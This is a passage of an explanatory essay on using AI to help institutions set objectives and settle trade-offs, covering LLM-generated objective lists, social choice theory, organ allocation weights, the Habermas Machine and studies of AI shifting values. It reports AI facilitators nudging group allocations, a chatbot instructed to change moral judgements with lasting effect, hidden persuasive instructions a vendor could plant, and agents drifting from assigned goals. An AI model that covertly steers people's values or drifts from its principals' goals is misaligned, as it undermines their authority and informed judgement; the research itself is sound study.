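Simon and Siebert asked whether AI could produce a good list of objectives by itself. They chose six papers from the journal *Decision Analysis* in which analysts had worked out sets of objectives in detail. The papers covered the evacuation of large buildings, the assessment of junior soldiers, energy for the US Department of Defense, cybersecurity, automated driving, and early-stage drug development.

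The two researchers gave two prompts for each subject to GPT-4o mini, a small language model that OpenAI released in 2024. The simple prompt asked for a set of objectives in a single sentence and required each to begin with "maximize" or "minimize". The detailed prompt also explained the nine properties and told the model to give fundamental objectives, not means. The researchers separately scored all 12 sets from 1 to 7 on each property, then agreed on joint scores. At least one author from each original paper reviewed the result, and the researchers made a few adjustments.

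The AI's objectives were mostly sound when judged individually, with median scores of 6.25 for understandable and 5 each for controllable, measurable and operational. The sets as a whole were poor, with medians of 3 for essential and nonredundant, 2.75 for complete and decomposable, and 2 for concise. All but one of the prompts produced exactly 20 objectives.

Many of those 20 objectives were means rather than ends. For automated driving, the model proposed minimizing response time, a means to safety, but left out speed and comfort. For evacuations, it left out the risk to rescuers and the effect on friends and relatives. As in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, software that optimized only the 20 listed objectives could sacrifice the rescuers' safety.

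The sets for defence energy were an exception, scoring 6 and 5.5 for completeness. Simon and Siebert suggest that the model may have seen the public documents from which the original analysts took their objectives. If so, an AI system will produce the most complete lists when an institution has already published its goals, which are the goals the institution least needs help remembering.

The detailed prompt helped very little. Scores rose in 15 of 54 comparisons, usually by half a point, and fell in six. The model kept listing means despite the instruction not to.

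Simon and Siebert then tried two more techniques on the cybersecurity and drug-development cases. In one, they gave the model nine ways of helping people express their objectives, such as imagining an ideal option and describing what they would like about it. This is a form of chain-of-thought prompting, which guides a model through intermediate steps. In the other, they criticized the model's first set of objectives as an expert would, without supplying the right answer, and asked for a revision.

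They measured the gains with Cliff's delta, which is the chance that a randomly chosen score from one group is higher than one from another, minus the chance that it is lower. The delta for the detailed prompt over the simple one was 0.06. Compared with the detailed prompt, step-by-step guidance had a delta of 0.17, criticism 0.23, and the two together 0.39. With both, the sets shrank to six objectives. In the cybersecurity case, the score for nonredundancy rose from 2 to 5 and for decomposability from 1.5 to 4.5. Completeness rose only from 3 to 4, and in the drug-development case it fell from 5 to 4.5. The techniques therefore did more to remove surplus objectives than to find missing ones, and much of the gain depended on criticism that a board without a decision analyst could not supply.

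### The four-step procedure, applied to defence energy

From these results Simon and Siebert derive a way to divide the work:

1. People write their own list, and an AI system produces a separate one.
2. People merge the two lists, and check whether each objective that appears on only one of them is essential and not redundant.
3. The AI improves the wording of individual objectives, and people then make the set concise and decomposable.
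4. People check whether the result reflects what matters in the decision, and return to an earlier step if it doesn't.

Simon and Siebert demonstrate it on the defence energy case, with an invented human list of nine objectives and an AI list of 12. Six objectives appeared on both lists in some form, including lower costs, the safety of personnel and less dependence on foreign or hostile suppliers. They also kept three objectives that appeared on only one list. "Minimize energy consumption" came from the human list, and protecting the energy supply from attack and reducing the burden of transporting fuel and equipment came from the AI's.

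The model then reworded the nine objectives, changing "environmental protection", for example, to the protection of air, water and land from harm caused by energy use. Next, Simon and Siebert cut the set to six. They removed operational readiness because it matters only as a means to mission capability, and merged two objectives about disruption and sabotage into "minimize vulnerability of supply and logistics". The other five were protecting the environment, relying less on unsafe suppliers, keeping personnel safe, maximizing net economic impact and maximizing mission capability. In the final check, they noted that senior officials might also remove vulnerability, because at their level it is a means to safety and mission capability.

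The merger in step 2 involves value judgements, even though it looks like clerical work. The human list included domestic energy jobs and political friction, and the AI's list included the health effects of producing and using energy. The merged list has none of these as a separate objective. Jobs may count towards net economic impact, but the safety of personnel does not obviously cover the health of people who live near a fuel depot. These omissions do no harm in a demonstration, but in a real department, whoever merges the lists could drop an objective that the people with authority would have kept. Those people therefore need to see what was dropped and why.

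### What the scores can and cannot support

GPT-4o mini's scores are a poor guide to what a 2026 model would do, because language models have improved so much since then. Simon and Siebert tried some of their prompts on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-2 and saw the same broad pattern, except that Gemini gave shorter lists. But newer models have surpassed those too. They follow instructions much better, and one of them might find redundant objectives in its own set if a user asked it to check the set against the nine properties.

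The standard of comparison also came from a single school of thought. Keeney devised the nine properties, the six benchmark papers all appeared in one journal, and Simon and Siebert had each co-written one of them. Their separate scores agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.93, which shows that they applied the standard consistently but not that it is the right one. Three further cases from other journals gave similar results, which eases the concern about relying on one journal but doesn't test the standard itself. Simon and Siebert also judged completeness largely by the published lists, so the AI could lose points for missing objectives the experts had included but gain little for finding ones they had missed.

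A more serious gap for premise (b) is that nobody scored a list written by an ordinary manager. The AI's lists were compared with those of specialists who had worked on each problem at length, while the bus authority's board would be comparing an AI's list with what seven busy people could write from scratch. The only evidence on that comparison is a remark by Keeney, who wrote of the two evacuation lists, "Both lists are better than most individuals could create." He added that neither was fit for a careful analysis. The evacuation lists were among the worst for completeness, at 1.5 out of 7, so even a list that experts rate badly might help people who would otherwise miss half their own objectives.

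An AI's list of objectives helps only if it includes some that the board has not already thought of, no matter how complete the list looks. Even a bad list is useful if it does this. A trial would have to count the objectives that people adopt after seeing the AI's list and would not have found with a warning and a target. It would also have to track a real decision, which Simon and Siebert recommend as a next step.

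Earlier research on AI-generated goals was inconclusive. In one study that Simon and Siebert review, experienced teachers saw no significant difference in quality between education goals written by specialists and those written by ChatGPT. In another, participants preferred randomly selected goals to AI-generated ones.

Some newer work suggests that AI's weakness at producing whole sets of objectives may be easier to fix than it looked. *Doc2AHP* (2026) describes a system that builds a hierarchy of decision criteria from documents, and reports that the system's hierarchies are more logically complete than those a language model writes directly. In *LAMDA*, a language model turns people's discussions into an influence diagram, which shows how choices, uncertainties and values affect each other. The model then checks and redoes its work. Its developers applied *LAMDA* to conversations among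 disease-control experts about a hypothetical pandemic. The diagram still needed human review, but it started from what the experts had said they cared about. Bohanec, Rajkovic and Rajkovic tested ChatGPT and DeepSeek at every stage of a decision method, and found them helpful for collecting and organizing criteria but too inconsistent to support the whole process.

Most tests of AI in business strategy don't examine whether it can help people list their objectives. In the research that Harvard's D3 summarizes, language models and human experts judged which business model in each pair was better. A company could use a system that chooses well between such options and still not know whether it wants growth, independence or secure jobs for its staff.

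Simon concludes in INFORMS's *Generative AI Can Brainstorm Objectives but Needs Human Expertise for Decision Quality* (2025) that human analysts are essential to refine and validate what AI produces. He adds in MCI's *Where AI Ends, Human Expertise Begins* (2026) that "deciding what truly matters remains a human task". That remark could mean that AI cannot tell ends from means, which a better model might disprove. Or it could mean that people should have the final say over an institution's objectives. The scores would then be irrelevant, because premise 2 of the argument for restriction would apply equally to a system that scored 7 on everything.

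### Why people should write their own list first

Simon and Siebert have people list their own objectives before seeing the AI's, to avoid anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first thing one sees. They also worry that people will accept the AI's first answer and stop. A list of 20 well-worded objectives looks finished, and a board that starts from it may spend its meeting on the wording.

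The best evidence for this order is the 2010 experiment in which people who saw sample objectives had more gaps in their own lists. This evidence is indirect, because the samples were four short phrases on paper, not a long list from an AI system. A longer list includes more objectives but gives people less reason to think for themselves. Conversation carries a further risk, since *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) reports that a short exchange with a language model can temporarily shift people's priorities.

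The AI's list is still worth reading afterwards. In the same research, people who had finished their own lists found seven or eight more objectives on the master list. An AI system can draft something like a master list for a decision that nobody has studied before. Bond and colleagues recommend consulting a master list, if one exists, only after thinking independently. They give groups similar advice, because members who hear each other's ideas too early may abandon their own.

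AI could also help without proposing any objectives. A language model could interview each board member privately, give the warning about missing objectives, ask for nine more, and keep asking why each one matters. This would use the remedies that worked in 2010 and avoid the one that backfired, although the model could still steer people by choosing which questions to pursue.

Each member of the bus authority's board would write a list alone and try to double its length before the chair combined the lists. The board would open the AI's list only after that. It should go through the AI's list item by item, as the participants in the experiments did, because a general request to add anything missing produced almost nothing. If the AI proposes an objective that nobody had written down, such as getting night-shift workers home safely, a member who wants to adopt it should explain why it matters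 to the authority. The board should also group similar objectives before weighting them. People tend to give a subject more total weight when a list divides it into more parts, so six separate entries about punctuality could make it seem more important than the outlying districts.

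## Using AI to help groups settle trade-offs

A group that agrees on its objectives still has to decide what to give up when it can't achieve them all. The bus authority's board could agree on every objective and still split over whether to concentrate service or spread it out. Its two networks are equally good if a percentage point of coverage is worth 400 riders a day, so a member who values a point at 300 riders will choose the concentrated network, and one who values it at 500 will choose the spread-out one.

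The board has to combine these rates, and the result can depend on the method. Suppose three members say 300, 300 and 900. The average is 500, which favours the spread-out network, although two of the three prefer the concentrated one. The median, or middle answer, is 300, which favours the concentrated network. Software can calculate either figure, but somebody has to choose which one to use.

### Majorities that run in a circle

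The median works well when members disagree about a single number. If each member prefers rates closer to their own, the median rate beats or ties with every other rate in a majority vote, a result that the Scottish economist Duncan Black published in 1948. It can fail when the options don't fall along one line. Suppose three members have a grant to spend on more frequent buses in busy streets, new routes in outlying districts, or night buses:

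| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | Busy streets | Outlying districts | Night buses |
| Member 2 | Outlying districts | Night buses | Busy streets |
| Member 3 | Night buses | Busy streets | Outlying districts |

Members 1 and 3 prefer busy streets to outlying districts. Members 1 and 2 prefer outlying districts to night buses. Members 2 and 3 prefer night buses to busy streets. Whatever the board picks, two of the three members would prefer a different option. The Marquis de Condorcet described this problem in 1785.

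The order of voting then decides the winner. If the chair first calls a vote between busy streets and outlying districts, and then one between the winner and night buses, night buses win. If the chair starts with outlying districts and night buses, and then puts the winner to a vote with busy streets, busy streets win. An AI system that drew up the agenda could therefore choose how the board spends the grant without recommending anything.

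The American economist Kenneth Arrow showed in *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951) that the trouble goes beyond majority voting. He considered rules that take each voter's ranking of three or more options and return a ranking for the group, and set four conditions:

- The rule works whatever rankings the voters submit.
- If every voter prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's order of any two options depends only on how the voters order those two.
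- No single voter's preferences always prevail.

Arrow proved that no rule meets all four conditions. Majority voting on pairs of options fails because, with the three members above, it produces a cycle instead of a ranking.

An AI system asked to find "the" group objective has to give up one of the theorem's conditions even if it has a perfect record of every member's ranking, so two equally accurate systems could return different objectives for the same board. The theorem applies equally to a human chair, so it isn't a reason to prefer a human chair to an AI system. It also doesn't make group decisions arbitrary, since many sets of rankings contain no circle.

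The theorem also covers only rules that use rankings. A system that uses how strongly each member feels can avoid it, but then somebody must decide how to compare the strength of different members' feelings.

### Setting the weights for donated lungs

In the United States, the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) writes the rules for which patient is offered a donated organ first. Donated lungs are scarce. According to *A comprehensive simulation framework for evaluating U.S. lung allocation policies*, 3,710 people joined the waiting list in 2024, and nearly 1,000 were still waiting after that year's transplants.

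The old rules sorted patients into classes, partly by their distance from the donor, and a score ranked them within each class. A very sick patient just outside a boundary could rank below a healthier one just inside it. As *Inconsistent values and algorithmic fairness* recounts, OPTN's board approved a different approach in December 2018. Under "continuous distribution", every consideration adds points to a single score, and no boundary overrides the others. Lungs came first, and hospitals began using the new score in March 2023. It divides 100 points as follows:

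| What earns points | Maximum |
|---|---|
| Risk of dying without a transplant | 25 |
| Expected survival after a transplant | 25 |
| Being under 18 | 20 |
| Biological features that make a match hard to find, such as blood type and height | 15 |
| Ease of getting the lungs to the patient | 10 |
| Having been a living organ donor | 5 |

These weights determine who goes first. Suppose one patient is rated 0.8 out of 1 for urgency and 0.4 for expected survival, while another is rated 0.4 and 0.9, and they are otherwise alike. The second patient leads by 32.5 points to 30. The previous score counted urgency twice as heavily as survival. With that ratio and the same ratings, the first patient would lead.

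OPTN had several sources of evidence about what the weights should be. *A revealed preference analysis to develop composite scores approximating lung allocation policy* (Stewart, Wood and colleagues, 2021) used the ranked lists of patients that the old rules had produced to estimate how much each factor had counted. This gave OPTN a starting point. But like the bus authority's old timetables, the lists reflected what the rules had done, which may not be what anyone wanted.

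OPTN also invited patients, donor families and transplant staff to compare the considerations two at a time in a survey. The survey used the analytic hierarchy process, a method from the 1970s that turns such comparisons into weights. For example, a person might say that urgency matters twice as much as survival, survival three times as much as ease of transport, and urgency six times as much as ease of transport. These consistent answers give weights of 60, 30 and 10 percent. If the last answer were three times instead of six, the answers would conflict, and the method would give compromise weights of about 53, 33 and 14 percent.

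People can answer such questions without knowing how their weights would affect patients. *Reshaping National Organ Allocation Policy*, by Theodore Papalexopoulos and colleagues, describes a tool that shows these effects. A conventional simulation tests one set of weights at a time. The team used the results of many simulations to train a model that could quickly predict the effects of other weights. An optimizer then searched for the weights that did best on one outcome while keeping the rest within chosen limits. The committee could see, for instance, how many deaths on the waiting list it might prevent by letting lungs travel further.

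OPTN's lung committee, which includes doctors and patients, decided which outcomes mattered. It treated the survey as advice and recommended the weights, which the board adopted. The tool did not determine how much extra travel a prevented death would justify, so this is a clear case of AI as an adviser. The tool also avoids a weakness of the survey by showing people what they would give up, because "twice as important" is vague until they see that.

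OPTN later changed the points for blood type, in September 2023, after early data showed that patients with type O were getting fewer transplants. In November 2025 its board changed the lung policy by emergency action, in response to a directive about inequities from the federal agency that oversees it. The change had not taken effect as of February 2026, according to OPTN (2026), and the public was due to comment only after the board had approved it. Krynychka and Hartwig (2026), in *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation*, report that transplant rates have risen under the new score. This is evidence about the policy, but it doesn't show whether the tool improved the choice of weights, because no second committee chose weights without it.

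Work on the kidney version stopped in July 2025, although the committee had gone through many of the same steps, including rating scales, public input and a first request for modelling (OPTN, *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys and Pancreata Update*). It also had newer tools, which *Modernizing the Design Process for US Organ Allocation Policy* (Pivo, Alcorn and colleagues, 2025) presents as an overdue advance on the computer simulations that policymakers have used since 1995. OPTN's minutes (2025) record the committee's frustration, and its November summary still described the project as paused. When the executive committee reviewed its priorities in February 2026, it discussed the lung change but not the kidney project.

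An earlier reform of the kidney rules took 20 years, including many rounds of public consultation. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) praise the result in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, but cite the delay as a reason for faster ways of consulting people.

### The Habermas Machine

Several of them had already built one at Google DeepMind. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, called it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. It works in these steps:

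1. About five people each write a paragraph, in private, on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts possible group statements from their paragraphs.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combines the predicted rankings.
4. The people rank the best drafts themselves, and the same voting rule picks a winner.
5. Each person criticizes the winner in private. The system writes new drafts, and the group votes again.

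Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, add that the system draws 16 drafts, keeps the predicted winner, and does this four times to produce the four statements people see.

The voting rule, the Schulze method, can return a winner even when majorities prefer draft A to B, B to C, and C to A. But it violates Arrow's third condition, so adding another draft can change the order of two that were already there. The designers wanted a rule that would not split the vote between near-identical drafts. An earlier version of the system used predicted strength of support instead of rankings. Tessler and colleagues (2026) warn that relying on strength of support may reward exaggeration.

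The experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. To compare the system with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and picked one member of each at random to write the group's statement. These mediators received training and could earn a bonus for statements the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human's 56 percent of the time. They also endorsed the machine's statements more strongly, even after the researchers adjusted for their greater length. However, the mediators weren't professionals and couldn't revise their statements after criticism.

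Groups also became less divided. The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the percentages of a group on each side, so a four-to-one split scores 60 points (80 − 20). Agreement rose by about eight points on average. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 22.8 to 38.6 percent. Agreement did not rise in groups whose members only read and rated each other's opinions, so the statements seem to have made a difference. But views converged similarly in rounds where the human mediator's statement won, so the benefit may come from having a mediator who consults people privately, whether or not the mediator is an AI.

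A virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people, chosen to represent the UK population, gave similar results. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60 to 75 percent, while views on Brexit did not change.

### What agreement on a text leaves open

All seven members of the bus board could endorse the statement "We want a network that serves the whole city and attracts as many riders as possible." Their agreement would not settle the trade-off, just as their unanimous vote for a night bus did not, so the planners would still not know which network to run.

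Critics of the Habermas Machine think its design overemphasizes agreement. In *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, Palomo Hernández argues that it limits people to writing and rating opinions in private, when democratic deliberation should involve reasoning together in public. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarizes a related objection by the scholar Volpe, who holds that Habermas himself did not make consensus the goal of discussion.

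The designers have several replies. In 2024 they wrote that people may endorse a statement because the process was fair, and that different views can persist afterwards. In a 2026 paper they added that the system's output is a proposal for people to approve or reject, and that it can take the form "the group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y". A board could use such a statement to decide what to vote on. But the designers trained the system to win endorsement, and a vague statement is often easier to endorse than an exact account of a disagreement. They acknowledge that this could produce bland statements in large groups. As one remedy, they suggest dividing 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then combining the tables in stages, so that people can check the statement at every stage.

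A better test would also check whether people understand why they disagree. Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, recommends a measure from political science that compares how similar two people's reasons are with how similar their policy choices are. Two board members who both say that night workers matter most, but rank the three uses of the grant in opposite orders, would score badly even if both had signed the same statement. Members who disagree can still score well if their choices differ about as much as their reasons do.

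Another objection is that a group statement may underrepresent minority views. Evidence from Tessler and colleagues in 2024 is fairly reassuring on average. They estimated how far each text leaned towards either side of a question. Minorities made up 29 percent of the divided groups on average, and their views had a weight of 29 percent in the first statements and 36 percent in the revised ones. But people's own opinions moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority.

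An average doesn't protect any particular minority. Chooi and colleagues point out that the Schulze method lets a slim majority override everyone else. In their example, a system writes 100 statements, of which 99 are neutral and one insults a minority. If a slight majority prefers the insult and everyone regards the neutral statements as interchangeable, the insult wins.

Chooi and colleagues propose giving minorities a veto that strengthens with their size. A group that makes up a share *t* of the voters can block a statement if all its members prefer the same set of alternatives to it, and that set contains more than 1 − *t* of all the alternatives. Two members of a seven-person board are about 29 percent of it, so they could block a draft if they both preferred the same eight of ten drafts to it. In the example of the insult, any group larger than one percent of the voters could block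 it. Chooi and colleagues prove that if a small margin is added to the threshold, there is always a statement that no group can block. But the protection depends on the drafts. If the model writes ten statements that all neglect the outlying districts, their representatives can block only the worst of them.

### Later experiments with groups

The 2026 paper still lists as open questions whether people would take part in good faith when the political stakes are real and whether they could learn to manipulate the system by misreporting their views. In later experiments with other AI systems, results varied with the task.

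In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), groups of three discussed how to split real money among charities, a task close to a board's work of dividing a budget. In the 675-person study that compared AI facilitators with no facilitator, the facilitators did not significantly increase agreement, perhaps because groups already agreed so much without them. Participants still preferred having one, often because they felt it included everybody, although it did not even out how much each person contributed.

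The AI facilitators also reduced the average share that participants gave to the Global Fund for Women, by 3.8 or 5.5 percentage points depending on the facilitators' instructions. The transcripts suggest that this happened because the facilitators repeated unusual proposals when summing up, which made those proposals more prominent. Parisi and colleagues used general-purpose models in a live five-minute chat, so this was not a test of the Habermas Machine. But it shows that a summary can shift a trade-off even when the overall level of agreement stays the same.

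AI facilitation did much better on a task with a right answer. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, asked 138 groups of three to choose the best of three job candidates. Each member had information the others lacked, and the group could identify the best candidate only by sharing it. The AI, which did not know the answer, summarized the discussion, encouraged quiet members and questioned early agreement. The share of groups that unanimously chose the right candidate rose from 32.6 to 56.5 percent.

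The bus board's split between districts has no right answer of this kind, but its members may disagree partly because they know different things. One may have heard from the hospital, and another may have seen the budget forecast. AI is more likely to help them share what they know than to resolve any disagreement that remains.

*Habermolt*, a 2026 system, goes further and has AI representatives deliberate in people's place. The paper's reason is that even with a fast AI mediator, people still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. Flechtner's results suggest caution. In 1,980 discussions among groups of five AI agents, the agents argued as politely and carefully as people do, but started with only about a third of the diversity of views found in human assemblies. Giving the agents different personas did not make them deliberate like people. An agent briefed in detail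 by a real board member might represent that member better than a persona would, but the member would need to check that it did.

### A redistribution rule designed to win votes

An AI system can also search for a new policy and use people's votes as the measure of success. *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), by Raphael Koster and colleagues at DeepMind, tested this in a game. Four players received unequal amounts of money, and each decided how much to put into a common fund. The fund grew by 60 percent, and a rule then divided it among the players.

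Suppose, for simplicity, that there are only two players. One has 10 coins and contributes 5, and the other has 4 and contributes all 4. The fund grows from 9 coins to 14.4. Three standard rules divide it differently:

| Rule | What determines a player's share | Richer player gets | Poorer player gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | Nothing, since everyone gets the same | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| Libertarian | The number of coins contributed | 8.0 | 6.4 |
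| Liberal egalitarian | The fraction of their own coins contributed | 4.8 | 9.6 |

The researchers trained a model to imitate human players, then had an AI system search for the rule that would win the most votes from the simulated players. When real people played under the AI's rule and a standard one, a majority voted for the AI's. Its rule mostly rewarded players for the fraction of their coins they contributed, and gave back almost nothing to those who contributed less than about half.

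The AI chose the redistribution rule by a standard the researchers had set, which was winning a majority of votes. It was therefore pursuing an objective it had been given, though within the game it also set policy for the players. If the researchers had instead told it to maximize the total contributed, or the income of the worst-off player, it might have chosen a different rule.

Voting gives the people affected a say. But a vote doesn't record how much someone cares, and three poorer players can outvote one richer player however much the rule takes from him. Koster and colleagues recognized this danger of a tyranny of the majority. On the bus network, the majority could be the people who live near busy streets, and a system that maximized votes might take away the outlying districts' only route. An institution that uses such a system therefore has to decide beforehand what a majority may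 not do.

### Recording why people want something

Votes, rankings and survey weights all leave out people's reasons. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) considers this a basic flaw. The paper argues that an AI system perfectly aligned with an organization can still do harm if the organization's goals conflict with what other people value, so AI and institutions need to be aligned together. Its co-authors include Tessler and Bakker, who worked on the Habermas Machine.

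Edelman and colleagues argue that the usual ways of recording values are too crude to help groups settle trade-offs. A preference for career over family looks the same whether it comes from ambition or social pressure. Written principles can include more of the reasons behind a value, but they leave too much to interpretation. An AI told to "be helpful" could give a student the answers to a take-home exam, explain the concepts, or refuse to help. Edelman and colleagues instead propose "thick models of value", which record what a value is for and how it relates to others, and try to separate lasting values from impulses and slogans.

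Their main example is moral graph elicitation, developed by Oliver Klingefjord and colleagues. A language model interviews people about a difficult case, such as how ChatGPT should advise a Christian girl who is considering an abortion, and asks what they would pay attention to in making the choice. Some people who first wanted ChatGPT to quote the Bible said, on reflection, that they cared about her being able to talk to mentors with more life experience. Participants then judge whether a person who moves from one value to another in that situation becomes wiser. An algorithm uses the resulting network of comparisons to pick the values that the group considers wisest. In a representative sample of Americans, 89 percent agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value did not win.

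The interviews resemble the questions decision analysts ask to separate means from ends. A bus board member who says "no cuts to Route 9" might care about elderly residents being able to reach the clinic, and a shared van could also take them there. When members are defending positions that are really means, the interviews could resolve a disagreement that would remain after a vote.

Some disputes would remain, because members can understand each other's reasons and still weigh them differently. Judgements about which value is wiser can also form a cycle, just as preferences can. An algorithm may still produce a winner, but the choice of algorithm then matters as much as the choice of a voting rule. The designers also chose "wiser" as the standard. Edelman and colleagues describe thick models as mostly theoretical, with few working examples. A public body could try the interviews now, but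 it would still need people with the authority to set the weights.

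## Whether AI advice changes what people and institutions value

A language model that interviews people about their values, drafts a list of objectives, or writes a statement for a group could change the values it is supposed to record. Premise (c) of the argument for participation is that AI can help without shifting people's values or taking over their authority. Researchers have begun to test the claim about values.

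### Four kinds of change, and what separates them from learning

Suppose the members of the bus authority's board start discussing the authority's goals with a language model. At least four things could change:

- A member's priorities could shift for a while. She cares more about ridership for the rest of the evening, and by morning she doesn't.
- Her priorities could shift for good, so that she still puts ridership first a year later.
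- The authority's goals could drift. Ten years on, it plans its whole network around ridership, although the board never voted for that and most members would still say that coverage matters.
- The goals of an AI agent could drift. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision. The authority tells its agent to protect coverage, and the agent's plans do so less and less as the project goes on.

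Value drift occurs when a person, institution or AI system gradually comes to treat different things as important without anyone having decided on the change. An institution can drift while its members' own values stay the same, for instance when it starts to pursue a measure of its aim instead of the aim itself.

A change in values isn't bad merely because advice caused it. If a member who had never thought about night-shift workers hears about them from an AI system and starts giving them weight, most people would call that learning. The simplest sign of learning is that she is aware of the change. If she can say that she used to put coverage in the suburbs first and that the figures on night shifts changed her mind, she can defend the change or reverse it. But people also learn much without noticing, so a lack of awareness is a warning sign but doesn't prove that the change was bad.

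A stricter test is endorsement on reflection, meaning whether she would approve of the change after some time away from the adviser, knowing how it came about. But she would be judging by her new priorities, so if the adviser had talked her into caring only about ridership, she would be glad of it. A written record of what she wanted beforehand, or the opinion of a colleague who never consulted the system, makes the test less circular.

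Being able to reverse a change in values limits the harm if the change was a mistake, but it doesn't show whether the change was good. Most parents could not go back to caring as little about their children as they did before the children were born, and few people think this makes their love suspect.

It also helps to ask whether a different adviser would have persuaded the member of a different view. If a model that favours ridership and one that favours coverage would each have persuaded her, her new view probably depends more on which one she talked to than on the merits of either network.

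### Ten minutes with a neutral chatbot

*Deflecting the Value Compass* reports an experiment in which Hasibur Rahman, Malak Sadek and Smit Desai tested advice that was meant to be neutral. In each of three rounds, the 200 participants, all adults in the United States, read a real dilemma from an online forum, wrote advice for the poster, and filled in a questionnaire about their own values. One poster had been offered a better-paid job in another city, but their partner liked the city where they lived.

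Only the second round involved AI. Before writing their advice, 150 participants discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The researchers told all three models to act as a "thinking partner" and not to recommend anything or advocate any values. The other 50 participants, the control group, read a fixed text, drawn from the output of the same three models, that restated the considerations already in the dilemma.

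The questionnaire contains short descriptions of people, and participants rate how much each one resembles them, from 1 to 6. Each round used 19 new descriptions. Seven concern personal values such as independence, pleasure, achievement and power, and ten concern social values such as tradition, security and care for others. The other two belong to neither group. The main score is a difference between two averages:

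$$\text{personal focus} = \text{mean of the 7 personal ratings} - \text{mean of the 10 social ratings}$$

Someone who averages 4.0 on the personal descriptions and 4.4 on the social ones scores −0.4, which is about where every group started. Subtracting one average from the other also means that a person who rates everything high doesn't seem to have different priorities from one who rates everything low.

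After the conversations, personal focus had risen more than in the control group with all three models:

| Model | Extra rise in personal focus | In standard deviations (*d*) |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| Claude | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| Gemini | 0.31 | 0.37 |

If scores follow a bell curve, a shift of this size would move a person from the middle of the original group to between its 64th and 70th percentiles. Most of the shift came from participants giving higher ratings to achievement and power. Their ratings for concern for others barely fell.

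By the third round, which used a new dilemma and no AI, the differences from the control group had shrunk to between −0.06 and 0.08, which chance could easily produce. Most of the gap closed because the people who had talked to a model moved back, and about 0.1 of it closed because the control group's score kept rising. People who had talked to a model still differed less from each other in how strongly they put some values ahead of the rest, although they did not rank the values more alike.

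The effect faded, which suggests that the conversations changed what people paid attention to rather than what they believed. Someone who had learned a good reason to give ambition more weight would presumably have used it again in the next dilemma, which set the same kinds of values against each other. By the criteria above, this looks more like a passing influence than learning.

A temporary influence on people's values can have lasting results, because the values on a person's mind when they make a decision predict the choice better than the values they hold in general. If the bus board consults a model half an hour before voting on buses that last 12 years, the model's influence on the members' values may be gone by the next morning, but the authority will have the buses for their full life.

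The board would also have trouble noticing that its priorities had changed. Participants rated the models on seven scales, including trust and whether the model had behaved rightly, and their ratings did not predict whose priorities had moved. Asking members whether the adviser seemed fair would therefore be a poor way to detect a change.

The researchers did not score what the written advice recommended, so the experiment doesn't show whether anyone's decision changed. Talking to a model also took about four minutes longer than reading the fixed text, and nobody talked to a human partner, so any good discussion might have had the same effect. The questionnaire also can't show which priorities were better. People who advise a stranger may start by underrating the stranger's own interests, and a conversation could correct that.

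Even so, the result is a problem for using language models to find out what people value, because a model's profile of someone at the end of an interview may partly describe the effects of the interview. The researchers suggest measuring people's priorities beforehand, or again after a delay. The bus board could do both by having members write down their priorities before the first conversation and wait until the next meeting to vote.

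### A chatbot told to change people's minds

The shift can last longer when a model is instructed to argue for one side. *Deflecting the Value Compass* summarizes an experiment by Teng and colleagues in which people chatted for five minutes with a chatbot instructed to change their moral judgements. Their judgements were still different two weeks later, while chats on an unrelated subject did not change people's judgements. People found the two kinds of chatbot about equally likeable and convincing.

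Teng and colleagues measured verdicts on moral questions, while Rahman, Sadek and Desai measured general priorities, which may explain part of the difference in how long the effects lasted. Lasting influence doesn't require AI. In an older study, a 30-minute exercise designed to make people value helping others still had a detectable effect four weeks later.

Research on writing assistants that favour one side of a debate found that most users did not notice the influence, and that telling them about the influence did not reduce it. This weakens the case for relying on each user to spot the bias as a safeguard.

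Premise (c) therefore holds in a limited form. A model instructed to stay neutral seems able to help people without changing their priorities for long, but a few lines of instructions could turn a similar model into a persuader. A company that sells software for busy routes might include such lines in the instructions for the software's AI adviser, and the board could not detect them from the conversation. It would have to read the instructions, or put the same question to a second system with the opposite leaning and see whether members who used one system reached different conclusions from members who used the other.

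### People who ask for a verdict

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude in one week of December 2025, to see what people do when researchers don't choose the topic, as they do in experiments. It looked for signs that the conversations might leave people "situationally disempowered", which it defines as having inaccurate beliefs about reality, making inauthentic value judgements, or acting in ways that don't fit their values.

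The paper illustrates the definition with a man deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI system could distort his beliefs by persuading him that the forest is scrubland. It could pressure him, without his noticing, into thinking that jobs should always come before nature, although this isn't what he values. Or it could draft a public comment that argues for the wrong side, which he sends without checking.

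Researchers cannot determine a person's authentic values from a transcript, so the study mainly measures potential, meaning whether a conversation is of a kind that could have such an effect. Sharma and colleagues compare this to a doctor's power over a patient. The patient depends on the doctor for information and treatment, which creates the potential for harm whether or not the doctor misuses that power. They do not treat deference as harmful in itself, but they think it can become harmful without informed consent or safeguards.

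One AI model filtered out conversations with no bearing on the question, such as purely technical ones, and another graded the rest. More than 95 percent of its grades were within one level of a human rater's. Anthropic, which makes Claude and employed two of the paper's four authors when they wrote it, gives these rates for value judgements:

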